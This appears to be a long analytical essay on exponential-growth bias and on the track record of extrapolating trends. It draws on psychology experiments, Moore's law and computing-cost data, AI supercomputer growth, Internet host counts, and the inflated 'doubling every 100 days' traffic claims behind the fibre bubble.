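Schonger and Sele found that people underestimated exponential growth less when they were given the doubling time instead of the percentage growth rate. The participants still underestimated it, even though they were well educated and knew that people tend to do so.

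People also make errors when they compare growth rates. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Schonger and Sele asked how many cases a slower spread would prevent. The answer should equal the difference between the number of cases with fast and slow growth, but in two versions of the question, 66% and 76% of participants gave a number smaller than the difference between their own estimates of the two. People who do this with technology will underestimate how much a long-range forecast depends on the doubling time.

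### Linear and logarithmic charts

People underestimate exponential growth less when it is charted on a logarithmic scale. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots, either by pointing or by giving a number. The participants extended linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones. When the data were noisy, they sometimes mistook an exponential curve for a quadratic one. The errors were smaller on logarithmic scales and among people who knew more mathematics. A logarithmic scale presumably helps because it turns exponential growth into a straight line, which people extend accurately.

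Hutzler and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found a similar pattern with 122 participants who saw charts of an epidemic. Underestimates were largest on linear scales and later in the epidemic, while predictions from logarithmic charts were closer to the target.

Logarithmic charts can mislead readers in other ways. *The exponential growth bias in graphs* found in an experiment that both linear and logarithmic scales strongly affected how people interpreted a graph when the scale didn't suit the context. On a logarithmic axis that starts at 1, for example, 10,000 is only a third higher than 1,000, so a reader who judges amounts by height will think that little has changed. In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), people with more mathematical education did no better than others before a short lesson, but learned more from it.

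A logarithmic chart also doesn't show whether the growth will last. The early part of an S-curve looks almost straight on it too, so a reader who extends the line is assuming that growth isn't close to a limit.

### Doubting that growth is exponential

A low forecast is evidence of exponential growth bias only if the forecaster accepts that the growth will be exponential. For example, a forecaster shows this bias if they accept that a quantity will start at 1 and double every year for ten years, but predict that it will reach 100 instead of 1,024. If they predict 500 because they expect a ceiling of 1,000, their arithmetic is correct, and they can be wrong only about the ceiling.

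The number-series experiments don't separate these cases completely. The simplest polynomial through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 fits the five figures as well as the exponential does, but it reaches only about 4,350 when the exponential reaches 22,026. Anyone who gave that answer would count among the 90% who fell below half of the correct value. The polynomial can't explain the two-thirds of participants who answered below a tenth of the correct value, or about 2,200. An expected ceiling doesn't explain the low answers in the 1978 experiment well either, because Wagenaar and Timmers told the students to assume that the process "goes on uninhibited". The interest questions and the last coronavirus experiment are better evidence of the bias, because participants knew the growth rate.

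Outside the laboratory, doubting an exponential is often reasonable. Schonger and Sele point out that most or all of the processes people model as exponential have limits, and that a logistic curve may be more appropriate in the long run. A habit of guessing low could therefore sometimes produce a better forecast than correct compounding. The experiments can't measure the opposite mistake of extrapolating an exponential after growth has started to level off, because growth never levels off in their exponential problems.

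To find out which error a forecaster is making, one can ask for their expected doubling time and ceiling and calculate the level these imply. If their forecast is well below that level, they have underestimated the growth that follows from their own assumptions.

### Experts and AI forecasts

Unlike the participants in these experiments, professional technology forecasters can use a computer, take as long as they need and plot the data on a logarithmic scale, so their forecasts need not contain the errors of unaided intuition. Expertise may not protect them completely, however. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a systematic review, cites findings of the bias among people with advanced mathematical education.

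The laboratory tasks leave out the hardest parts of a technology forecast. The experimenter chooses the quantity and usually provides clean data or a known growth rate, and participants don't have to judge whether a new technique will arrive before the present one reaches its limits. AI forecasters face a problem closer to the one in surveys where researchers estimate what fraction of the way to human ability their own field has come.

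Some writers use the tendency to underestimate exponential growth to explain why people expect too little from AI. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI may be another example of this bias, and warn that policymakers may underestimate how fast change will come. In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025), the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser compares commentators who play down AI progress with those who played down the coronavirus in early 2020. Neither work tests whether the bias affects people's expectations about AI. Schrittwieser's comparison also assumes that AI capability is growing exponentially, as coronavirus cases did in March 2020, but many sceptics doubt that it is.

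## The record of computing hardware

In 1965 the trade magazine Electronics asked Gordon Moore, research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to forecast the next ten years of his industry. Moore plotted his few data points on a logarithmic scale and extended the line. His forecast became known as Moore's law, the rule that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Forecasters have since had some of their best results with exponential extrapolation in computing hardware, but they have also made some very large errors there.

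### Moore's five points

A chip, or integrated circuit, holds many components, such as transistors and resistors, on one piece of silicon. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, reasoned that at any time some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. A manufacturer wastes silicon and packaging if it puts fewer on each chip, and gets too many defective chips if it puts more. Moore put the lowest-cost number at 50 and wrote that it had roughly doubled every year. He saw no reason for the rate to change for at least ten years, which meant 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

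The chart behind this forecast had five points. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* gives the component counts.

| Year | Components | Yearly doubling from 1959 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1959 | 1 | 1 |
| 1962 | 7 | 8 |
| 1963 | 18 | 16 |
| 1964 | 34 | 32 |
| 1965 | 58 | 64 |
| 1975 (outcome) | 32,000 | 65,536 |

These counts are a reconstruction. Laws (2019), in *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts*, identified the likely devices from a note in Moore's handwriting, and four of the five matched the original chart. The first point is a single transistor, which Moore included because chips used the same manufacturing process. Without this point, the count still doubled about once a year between 1962 and 1965.

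A linear forecast that repeated the last yearly gain of 24 components would have predicted about 300 for 1975. Moore's *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995) lists 32,000 for the most complex chip on the market that year. Moore's forecast was too high by a factor of two, and the linear one was too low by a factor of more than 100.

That chip was a type of memory well out of the mainstream, according to the Electrochemical Society's history of the law. The largest memory chip in general use had less than half of the predicted 65,000 components. Against this more common chip, the forecast looks slightly worse, but still far better than the linear one.

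Other experts of the time found it hard to judge such numbers. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalls a panel of chip executives in 1964. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected that in about ten years the industry would produce 750 million logic gates, the basic switching circuits of a computer, per year. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips. If both had been right, 3,000 wafers a year would have supplied the whole industry. Moore thought Haggerty was perceptive and Knowles was ridiculous. The industry later reached Knowles's figure, and Haggerty's was far too low.

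Moore's forecast is famous because it was nearly right, so it can't show how often such extrapolations work. Statistical tests across many technologies are a better way to measure that.

### The revision of 1975

By 1975 the doubling had continued for sixteen years. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore split the growth since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines fitted about 32 times as many components into the same area. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to clever design that wasted less space:

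20 × 32 × 100 = 64,000.

Moore expected the first two trends to continue. The third was almost exhausted, because components in the newest memory chips already lay side by side, and he thought it could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade. The chart alone gave little sign of the coming slowdown, because its points still lay close to the old line.

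Moore was right about the change but wrong about when it would come because, as he wrote in 2006, "I knew too much." He knew that Intel, which he had co-founded in 1968, had more of the dense memory chips nearly ready, so he expected yearly doubling to last about five more years. Then engineers discovered that radiation from the packaging could erase data in these chips. Intel abandoned them, and the slope changed immediately.

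The first two factors alone give 640-fold growth in sixteen years, a doubling time of about 21 months. In 1995 Moore concluded that he should have extended this trend from 1975, because growth over the next twenty years followed it closely.

Many people give the doubling time in Moore's law as 18 months. Kurzweil (2001), in *Turing's Prophecy*, a talk he first gave in 1995, claims that Moore began with 24 months and later revised this to 18, but Moore's own papers give 12 months and then 24. Over twenty years, doubling every 18 months gives about 10,000-fold growth, while doubling every two years gives about 1,000-fold. Mollick (2006) argues that Moore's law is several laws that replaced one another, and that periodic revisions have made it look like a single accurate statement.

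### The effort behind the trend

Chip makers kept the trend going partly by aiming for it. According to Moore, a company that fell behind the leading edge suffered in both cost and performance. The industry's trade association set an explicit goal of a new generation of manufacturing technology every three years. Companies then moved to a new generation every two years to get ahead of their competitors, so components began to shrink faster. Forecasters can't count on a trend being sustained this way in a field that has no shared target.

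Staying on the curve also became more expensive. A typical piece of production equipment cost about $12,000 in 1968, and in 1995 Moore expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years. Chips also took more work to design. The National Academies' *Defining a Decade* (1997) describes chip complexity growing by about 60% a year and designers' productivity by about 20%. At those rates, the work needed to design a leading chip grows by about a third every year.

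Moore thought that money would eventually limit progress. Chip sales were about 0.1% of world output in 1986. Extending their growth gave 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025 and 100% by mid-century, so he concluded that the industry's growth had to slow. One of his extrapolations had gone wrong in a similar way. In 1975 he had expected wafers to keep growing as fast as chips, which implied a wafer 57 inches across in 2000. The industry was using 12-inch wafers in 2006.

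### Computing before the chip

Kurzweil treats Moore's law as the latest part of a much longer trend. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) describes "perfectly smooth, doubly exponential growth" in computation per dollar over 110 years. The trend runs through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In *Turing's Prophecy*, however, Kurzweil says that all calculators and computers since 1890 form an essentially straight line on a logarithmic chart. The two descriptions can't both be exact, because a double exponential curves upwards on such a chart.

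*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2007), gives a larger record, covering 253 devices and methods and starting with calculation by hand. One of his measures of performance comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who used such trends to compare computers with animal brains. The table gives the computing power of the median machine in each period, with doubling and halving times calculated from Nordhaus's growth rates.

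| Period | Computing power (by hand = 1) | Doubling time of power since previous period | Halving time of cost since previous period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | 11 years | 18 years |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | 29 years | 63 years |
| 1940s | 1,670 | 3.6 years | 13 years |
| 1950s | 118,000 | 1.5 years | 1.8 years |
| 1960s | 2.9 million | 1.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 1970s | 75 million | 2.8 years | 2.2 years |
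| 1980s | 150 million | 8.8 years | 2.4 years |
| 1990s | 40 billion | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 2000–2006 | 839 billion | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |

Before the Second World War, computing improved by around 3% a year, which Nordhaus thinks was close to the average for the whole economy. His statistical test places the break in the trend at 1944, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. Progress slowed in the 1970s and sped up again from about 1985. Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2002), an earlier version of the study, estimated that efficiency rose perhaps tenfold over the century before the war.

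Kurzweil is right that computing kept improving through several changes of technology, but Nordhaus's data don't support a smooth curve. The largest change in Nordhaus's series came during the Second World War. This counts against *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), an investor's extension of Kurzweil's chart, which claims that the world wars did not meaningfully change the long-term trend.

The choice of machines may explain part of the disagreement. Each dot on the investor's chart represents an attempt to build the best computer of its day. This is a reasonable way to follow the leading edge, but it shows little about the machines most people used. In 1946, the year of the electronic computer ENIAC, a Japanese abacus champion competed in Tokyo against the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan and won four of the five contests. A chart that includes ENIAC gives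 a very different impression of computing in 1946 than one that includes the office calculator.

The early data are weak as well. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considers the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for early machines can differ by a factor of three, an error that is barely visible on Nordhaus's chart of costs because the chart spans fifteen powers of ten. The machines also did different jobs. The tabulator for the 1890 US census, where Kurzweil's trend begins, could count people in categories but could not subtract, multiply or divide.

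A forecaster who extended the pre-war exponential trend of 3% a year would have been much too cautious. At that rate, computing power grows about twelvefold between 1920 and 2003, but the median machine of 2000–2006 was 47 billion times as powerful as that of 1900–1939.

### Dennard scaling and clock speed

For several decades after 1965, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Moore said in 1995, "By making things smaller, everything gets better simultaneously." The rule behind this is Dennard scaling, named after the engineer Robert Dennard.

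Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor s and reduce its voltage V by the same factor. Its capacitance C, the amount of charge it stores per volt, also falls by a factor of s, and the transistor can switch s times as often. The power it uses is proportional to

C × V² × f,

where f is the clock speed, the number of cycles the chip completes per second. The power per transistor therefore changes by a factor of

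(1/s) × (1/s²) × s = 1/s².

The transistor's area also shrinks by a factor of s², so power per unit of area stays the same. If s is 1.4, engineers can fit twice as many transistors into the same area and run them 1.4 times as fast without producing more heat.

Dennard scaling ended around 2004. Engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with the size of transistors, largely because very small transistors leak current. Moore described an insulating layer only a couple of molecules thick, which electrons could tunnel through. If the voltage stays constant while the clock speed still rises by a factor of s, each smaller transistor uses as much power as the larger one did, so fitting twice as many into the same area produces twice as much heat. Chip makers therefore largely stopped raising the clock speed.

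Until then, clock speed had appeared to grow exponentially at a dependable rate. In Nordhaus's data, the median rose from 182 million cycles per second in the 1990s to 1.8 billion in 2000–2006, doubling every two and a half years. At that rate the median would have reached about 29 billion by 2013, but processors have stayed at a few billion. In 2001, shortly before chip speed stalled, Kurzweil named it as an example of exponential growth. In 2010 he still wrote that components on chips "run faster because they are smaller".

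A chart from Our World in Data shows transistor counts rising in close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale since 1970. EEJournal put the largest chips of 2019 at several tens of billions of transistors. Moore's revised rate of doubling every two years, starting from 32,000 in 1975, gives 134 billion by 2019, which is only a few times too high after 44 years.

When clock speeds stopped rising, designers used the extra transistors for parallel computation, in which many parts of a chip work at the same time. Kurzweil had expected a new technology to continue the progress, but he thought it would be three-dimensional chips. Parallel computation helps only with work that programmers can divide into pieces.

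### Computation per dollar since 2000

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. It used standard tests of how quickly a computer completes one task and how many tasks it completes in a given time. The second measure benefits more from parallel computation. The paper also included graphics processing units (GPUs), chips built for video that suit AI because they do many calculations at once. The table shows how long the cost of computation took to halve, calculated from the paper's estimates.

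| Type of computation | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many tasks, whole numbers | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| One task, whole numbers | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years |
| Many tasks, decimal numbers | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
| One task, decimal numbers | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | cost rose |
| GPUs | no data | 2.1 years (from 2006) | 3.7 years |

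For whole-number work, the cost of completing many tasks fell about 500-fold between 2000 and 2022, while the cost of completing one quickly fell only about 22-fold. The 12.5-year figure is uncertain because the estimate behind it is not statistically distinguishable from no change. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and pandemic shortages may help explain the rise in the fourth row. They also caution that the tests mostly cover expensive servers.

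By their estimates, the cost of computing on ordinary processors fell less than half as fast in 2005–2015 as in the previous five years, although their abstract dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s.

The same price data can show either near-stagnation or steady progress overall, depending on how much computing moved to GPUs, which nobody has measured well. Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions. If the GPU share of computing grew from 1% in 2006 to only 5% by 2022, the combined cost of computation halved every 16 years after 2015. If it grew to 50%, the cost halved every 3.6 years.

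### The largest AI computers

The most powerful AI computers have improved much faster than the chips inside them, because their owners keep building larger ones. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the performance of leading AI computers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while the power they needed doubled every year. Dividing one by the other gives the gain in efficiency:

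2.5 ÷ 2 = 1.25.

Each unit of electrical power therefore delivered 25% more computation every year. Performance doubled about every nine months and grew 244-fold over six years, with a factor of 64 coming from increased power use and a factor of 3.8 from improved efficiency. With constant power and the same efficiency gains, performance would have doubled about every three years.

A similar calculation separates the effects of cheaper computation and higher spending. The price of GPU computation halved every 3.7 years, so a dollar bought about 21% more computation each year. At that rate, spending must roughly double each year for performance to grow 2.5-fold annually. The estimate is rough because the GPU price data end in 2022 and cover calculations at a higher numerical precision than AI developers often use.

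Moore's argument about the chip industry's share of world output applies to these computers too. Another ten years of yearly doubling would raise their power needs about a thousandfold. A forecaster who extends the 2.5-fold trend is therefore predicting the decisions of investors and electricity suppliers as well as progress in chip design.

### Forecasts from 1965, 1985 and 2005

The next table compares the forecasts people would have made at three different times by extending recent trends. The exponential forecasts assume that the doubling time of the preceding years stays the same. The second row uses Nordhaus's data to compare the median machines of the 1980s with those of 2000–2006. The third row uses Coyle and Hampton's estimates for many whole-number tasks.

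| Quantity and period | Linear forecast | Exponential forecast | Actual growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Components on the most complex chip, 1965–1975 | 5-fold | 1,024-fold | 550-fold |
| Computing power per dollar, mid-1980s to about 2003 | 6-fold | 200-fold | 345,000-fold |
| Computation per dollar, 2005–2022 | 9-fold | 21,000-fold | 28-fold |

A forecaster who assumed in 1965 that the number of components per chip would keep doubling every year would have done well for ten years, but less well after that. Yearly doubling from 1959 gives 69 billion components by 1995. The largest memory chips about to go on sale that year had on the order of 64 million transistors, roughly a thousand times fewer. The error in the date is more modest, since the trend would have produced such a chip in 1985, ten years early.

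A forecaster in 1985 would have been right to expect transistor counts to keep doubling about every two years. But extending the trend in computation per dollar would have given a forecast about 1,700 times too low, because prices began to fall much faster. Some of that acceleration may reflect changes in the mix of machines and the performance tests, but the forecaster could not have predicted such a large acceleration from the earlier trend.

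In 2005 the linear forecast would have been better, because it was too low by a factor of about three, while the exponential forecast was too high by a factor of about 750. A forecaster who followed transistor counts would still have done well, but one who followed clock speed would have failed almost immediately. Neither would have had a GPU trend to extend, because people began using GPUs widely for machine learning only around 2010.

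## The record of computer networks

Extrapolating the Internet's exponential growth led to one of the method's best-known successes and one of its most expensive failures. The number of connected computers roughly doubled every year between 1989 and 1996, so a forecaster who extended that trend could have predicted a mass network while the Internet was still tiny. Traffic doubled every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, and companies and investors who expected that rate to continue paid for far more capacity than anyone needed.

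### Kurzweil's forecast of the Internet

Kurzweil says that in the 1980s he foresaw the mass Internet by extrapolating the growth of a network that only a few thousand scientists used. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he remembers the network growing from 20,000 nodes to 40,000 and then 80,000 in successive years, which led him to expect 20 million by the mid-1990s. The figures in Kurzweil (2006) are half as large, with 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 nodes, and 10 million ten years later. Both projections follow from ten yearly doublings, which multiply a number by 1,024.

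The best record of those years is a count of registered computers, or hosts. *Internet Growth (1981-1991)* (Lottor, 1992) takes its early figures from the official register and its later ones from a program that searched the network's directory of names. It reports 1,961 hosts in October 1985, 5,089 in November 1986, 28,174 in December 1987 and 80,000 in January 1989.

These counts don't match either of Kurzweil's versions. In 1985, when he says he was writing his book, there were about 2,000 hosts, a fifth of the lowest figure he remembers. The number passed 10,000 in 1987 and took about sixteen months to reach 40,000, but Kurzweil remembers it taking two years. He may have used a different count. Lottor's program also missed many hosts before about 1988, because faults in the directory software blocked some of its searches.

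If Kurzweil's figures were wrong, the errors nearly cancelled out. Doubling 10,000 hosts every year from 1985 gives 10 million in 1995. MIT's *Internet Growth* lists 6.6 million hosts in July 1995 and 9.5 million in January 1996, so there were about 8 million in October 1995. Doubling Lottor's count of 1,961 every year gives only 2 million. The actual number doubled about every ten months over the decade, which made up for the smaller start.

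Kurzweil's predictions in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) were less specific than he remembers. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) quotes its prediction that by early in the next century, portable computers would be "gateways to international networks of libraries, data bases, and information services". The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* paraphrases another, of a worldwide network linking almost all organisations and tens of millions of individuals. Neither prediction includes a number of nodes or a doubling time, so the evidence that Kurzweil made the forecast by extending an exponential is his own later account.

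IEEE Spectrum also disputes how original the forecast was. By 1987 the French were using almost three million terminals of Minitel, a national online service, to look up telephone numbers and talk to strangers. In the United States, about 40 online services had 750,000 customers. If Kurzweil did the calculation, his contribution was to estimate when such a network would become very large.

Nobody could predict from the host count what people would use the network for or who would run it. In 1990 the networking consultant John Quarterman published a comprehensive survey of computer networks. According to *Internet Ascendant, Part 1*, a history of the period, he correctly predicted a single worldwide network for e-mail and file transfer. But he assumed that telephone companies and government postal and telephone agencies would run it, and gave the Internet no special role.

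The accuracy of an extrapolation also depended on which network was chosen. *Growth Trends in Wide-Area TCP Connections* (Paxson, 1994) reproduces a chart of BITNET, another academic network of the 1980s, whose growth followed a logistic curve and began to slow in 1986. Extrapolating BITNET's early growth would have greatly overestimated its later size, though the forecast might still have been right about networks in general.

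### Extending the host count from 1990

A forecaster in October 1990 didn't need Kurzweil's figures. Savetz (1994), in *Number of hosts connected to the Internet, from 1981 through 1994*, lists 159,000 hosts in October 1989 and 313,000 a year later. Linear extrapolation adds another 154,000 every year. Exponential extrapolation multiplies the number by 313,000 ÷ 159,000, or 1.97, every year. For October 1993 these give

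313,000 + 3 × 154,000 = 775,000

and

313,000 × 1.97³ ≈ 2.4 million.

Savetz's figure for that month is 2,056,000. The exponential forecast was 16% too high, and the linear one was too low by a factor of 2.7. The next table continues both forecasts.

| Date | Linear forecast | Exponential forecast | Hosts counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 1991 | 467,000 | 616,000 | 617,000 |
| October 1992 | 621,000 | 1.2 million | 1.1 million |
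| October 1993 | 775,000 | 2.4 million | 2.1 million |
| January 1996 | 1.1 million | 11 million | 9.5 million |
| End of 1999 | 1.7 million | 165 million | 72 million |
| January 2005 | 2.5 million | 4.9 billion | 318 million |
| January 2019 | 4.7 million | 64 trillion | 1.01 billion |

The later counts come from Computerworld's *Internet host numbers top 72 million* (2000), InternetNews' *The Ever-Expanding Web* (2005) and Statista's *Number of worldwide internet hosts in the domain name system (DNS)* (2019).

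The exponential forecast stayed within about 30% of the actual count for more than five years. By 2005 it was too high by a factor of 15, while the linear forecast was too low by a factor of 127. By 2019 the linear forecast was much closer than the exponential one, but it was still off by a factor of more than 200.

The exponential forecast did well partly because 1989–1990 was a good year to start from. Between October 1985 and December 1987, Lottor's count grew more than 14-fold, or about 3.4-fold a year. Extending that rate from December 1987 gives 37 million hosts in October 1993, 18 times the actual number. Some of the earlier increase may have come from Lottor's switch in 1986 from the official register to his program. Paxson found that growth averaged 140% a year over Lottor's whole series, but only 100% in its last three years, and 85% in the three years to October 1993. A forecast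 based on all the available data would have been less accurate than one based on only the latest two points.

### The end of the host survey

The doubling time kept getting longer. It was about a year in the mid-1990s, 16 months between January 1996 and the end of 1999, and 28 months over the following five years. The count reached about 900 million in 2012 and had risen only to 1.01 billion by January 2019. At that pace, it would have taken about 40 years to double. On a chart, the count looks like an S-curve with a ceiling just above one billion.

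The Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), which had run the survey since 1994, stopped it because it considered the numbers "too misleading" to distribute. It did not believe they showed the Internet's maximum size. The survey covered only IPv4, the older format for Internet addresses, which allows about 4.3 billion of them. The exponential forecast for 2005 in the table already exceeds that. As unused addresses ran short, the organisations that hand them out issued only 16 million new ones in 2017, down from 249 million in 2010. New devices increasingly used IPv6, a newer format, or joined private networks, where the survey could not detect them.

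The indicator had also been imperfect in the other direction. As ISC's *About the Internet Domain Survey* explains, a name in the directory doesn't prove that a machine exists. To estimate how many did, the surveyors sent a test message, called a ping, to 1% of the hosts. MIT's table shows that only about 1.7 million of the 9.5 million hosts in January 1996 would have answered. Over the previous year, the number of hosts rose by 94% and the estimated number that answered by 70%. (Some machines would not have answered because they were switched off or blocked such messages.)

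The survey also changed its method. It originally downloaded lists of names from each organisation, but by July 1997 it could not do this for a quarter of the domains it found. From January 1998 ISC instead looked up the name attached to each address, which it says counts something slightly different.

Still, a shortage of addresses can't explain the whole slowdown. InternetNews reports that the count rose by only 16.5% between 2002 and 2003, when addresses were still plentiful. Some of the early slowdown was probably real, since a population can't keep doubling its share of users once most people are online. The survey's limits probably explain much more of the flat stretch after 2012. ISC maintains that the Internet itself was not slowing down, but its survey can't confirm this because it didn't count the devices ISC thinks were responsible for the growth.

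Caslon's *Metrics guide* repeats an expectation from about 2000 that there would be around 500 million hosts by early 2003, but the growth rates that InternetNews gives imply about 170 million. Anyone who concluded from the slow growth of 2002 that the count was near its ceiling would also have been wrong, because growth then rose to about 36% a year for two years.

### The ARPANET fills up

Traffic, the amount of data a network carries, is harder to extrapolate than the number of hosts because it depends on what people do with their computers as well as on how many they connect. It also can't exceed the capacity of the lines.

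Early traffic on the ARPANET, the US defence research network from which the Internet developed, doubled about every four and a half months. Paxson cites measurements by Leonard Kleinrock, one of the network's designers, showing that traffic rose from about 100,000 packets (small blocks of data) a day in October 1971 to 30 times as many in August 1973. Growth then fell to about 25% a year because the network was operating close to its capacity.

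If the earlier rate had continued until March 1975, when Kleinrock's record ends, the ARPANET would have carried about 57 million packets a day. Growth had slowed to 25% a year, so it carried about 4.3 million, roughly a thirteenth as many. Unlike the ceilings of most S-curves, the ARPANET's could be calculated in advance from the capacity of its lines. But a forecaster could not have used that calculation to predict when someone would build faster lines. In 1986 the US National Science Foundation opened a new backbone, a set of long-distance lines connecting regional networks, that was no faster than the ARPANET. Traffic soon filled it, and later in the 1980s the foundation paid for lines about 27 times as fast.

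### Two years of explosive traffic

In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) estimated how much traffic US backbones carried each December. Their figures up to 1994 come from careful measurements of the National Science Foundation's backbone. Later figures are rougher because the commercial companies that took over published little data. In the next table, a terabyte is a trillion bytes, and the doubling times after 1996 use the midpoint of each range.

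| December | Terabytes a month | Doubling time since previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | 1.0 | – |
| 1992 | 4.4 | 11 months |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 13 months |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 3.7 months |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 11 months |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 12 months |

Traffic therefore doubled about once a year before and after a two-year burst of roughly hundredfold growth. Coffman and Odlyzko attribute the burst mainly to the World Wide Web. Browsers had become easy enough for many more people to use, and customers of older online services such as AOL and CompuServe began to use the Internet. This one-time move could add a great deal of traffic.

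Paxson's own study gave some warning of this. It followed the connections between one laboratory in Berkeley and the rest of the Internet from 1990 to 1994. Web connections grew about 300-fold a year for two years, while e-mail connections grew by 70% a year. Total traffic before 1995 doubled steadily each year, with no sign of how much the Web was about to add.

The best forecast for 2000 depended on when the forecaster made it. The next table extends the trends from the end of 1994 and the end of 1996.

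| Starting point and method | Forecast for December 2000 (terabytes a month) |
| --- | --- |
| 1994, same gain each year as in 1994 | 64 |
| 1994, doubling every year | about 1,000 |
| 1996, same average yearly gain as in 1995–1996 | about 4,500 |
| 1996, doubling every year | 24,000 |
| 1996, growing as fast as in 1995–1996 | about 13 million |
| Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate | 20,000–35,000 |

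Even the exponential forecast would have been at least 20 times too low if made in 1994. A forecast of yearly doubling made in 1996 was right, but the forecaster had to ignore the most recent growth rate to choose it. The linear forecast from 1996 was between four and eight times too low, a far smaller error than extending that recent burst of growth would have produced.

### "Doubling every 100 days"

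Many people in the industry extrapolated from the burst of growth, and until 2000 they kept saying that Internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, or every 100 days.

The claim was easy to check. Six years contain almost 22 periods of 100 days, so traffic would have grown about four-million-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000:

16.3 × 2^21.9 ≈ 64 million terabytes a month.

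That is at least 1,800 times Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate. Divided among the 150 million U.S. Internet users they assume, it comes to about 1.3 million bits a second per user, day and night. Odlyzko points out in *Internet growth* that most users had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day. Even if the doubling had started only at the end of 1996, it would have produced about 37 million terabytes a month.

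Andrew Odlyzko's *off-topic*, a summary he sent to a mailing list of network engineers, links the claim to Mike O'Dell and John Sidgmore of UUNet, the Internet subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom. UUNet ran the world's largest backbone, so outsiders had reason to believe that its executives knew how fast traffic was growing. Others repeated the claim with no more evidence. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US telecommunications regulator, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. Business Week was still printing the claim in October 2000.

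Some people who overstated the growth of Internet traffic had better data available. The London Internet Exchange is a place where network companies pass traffic to one another. In March 2000, its chairman said that its traffic doubled about every hundred days, according to Odlyzko's *Internet growth myths*. The exchange's own statistics showed a doubling time of between 180 and 230 days.

O'Dell also made a more careful claim, that UUNet's traffic was only doubling each year but its capacity had to grow eightfold. Odlyzko tested this by working backwards. In 2001 UUNet advertised enough of one type of high-capacity line to circle the earth ten times, about 250,000 miles. Eightfold growth for six years is a factor of 262,144, so at the end of 1994 the company would have had about one mile of it. (Odlyzko's slides give an eighth of a mile, because they count seven years of growth.)

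Odlyzko's correspondents help explain why so many engineers believed the claim or kept quiet about it. Those who had joined small companies in the late 1990s often saw their own traffic explode, in one case a thousandfold in two years, and assumed that everyone else's had too. New companies start from almost nothing and take customers from others, so their growth is weak evidence of how fast total traffic is growing. Engineers at large networks could see that the total was only about doubling each year. Some said nothing out of loyalty to colleagues, and some found the claim useful when they asked their managers for money.

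At the end of 2000, AT&T's Internet division was telling customers that Internet traffic grew tenfold a year. Its managers called in Odlyzko, who convinced them that traffic was only about doubling each year. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so the company was rapidly gaining market share, yet many people at the meeting seemed disappointed.

### Too much fibre

According to Coffman and Odlyzko, telecommunications shares crashed in 2000 when investors realised that the capacity already in place or under construction greatly exceeded demand. Investors had expected more growth in traffic than there was. Traffic had been doubling yearly since 1997 with no sudden slowdown, and records from the Australian company Telstra show the same steady growth until November 2000.

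The clearest link between the traffic claim and the overbuilding is what James Crowe told financial analysts in 2000. Crowe, the head of Level 3, which sold capacity on its fibre network, said that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fibre therefore couldn't meet demand within the next few years. Odlyzko thinks the claim surely helped inflate the bubble in optical networking shares and may also have encouraged investors to buy shares in Internet companies at any price. He doesn't estimate how much less would have been invested in the industry without it.

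Companies also believed that customers would immediately fill any capacity they built. In May 1998 the British academic network JANET doubled the capacity of its link to the United States, and within a week it announced that afternoon usage had almost reached the new limit. However, daily records show that traffic grew by less than a third. Idle capacity can still be useful. Odlyzko argues that people pay for fast connections, even ones they use only briefly, because they want quick responses.

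The industry had made the opposite error only a few years earlier. Around 1990, telephone companies and their suppliers expected demand to grow about as fast as telephone calls, at 10% a year. This described total traffic reasonably well while calls made up nearly all of it. Suppose data traffic is 1% of call traffic and doubles every year. In the first year, the total grows by 10.9%, hardly more than calls alone. In less than eight years, data traffic equals call traffic, and the total is growing by 55% a year. A forecaster who fits a curve only to the total will miss this acceleration.

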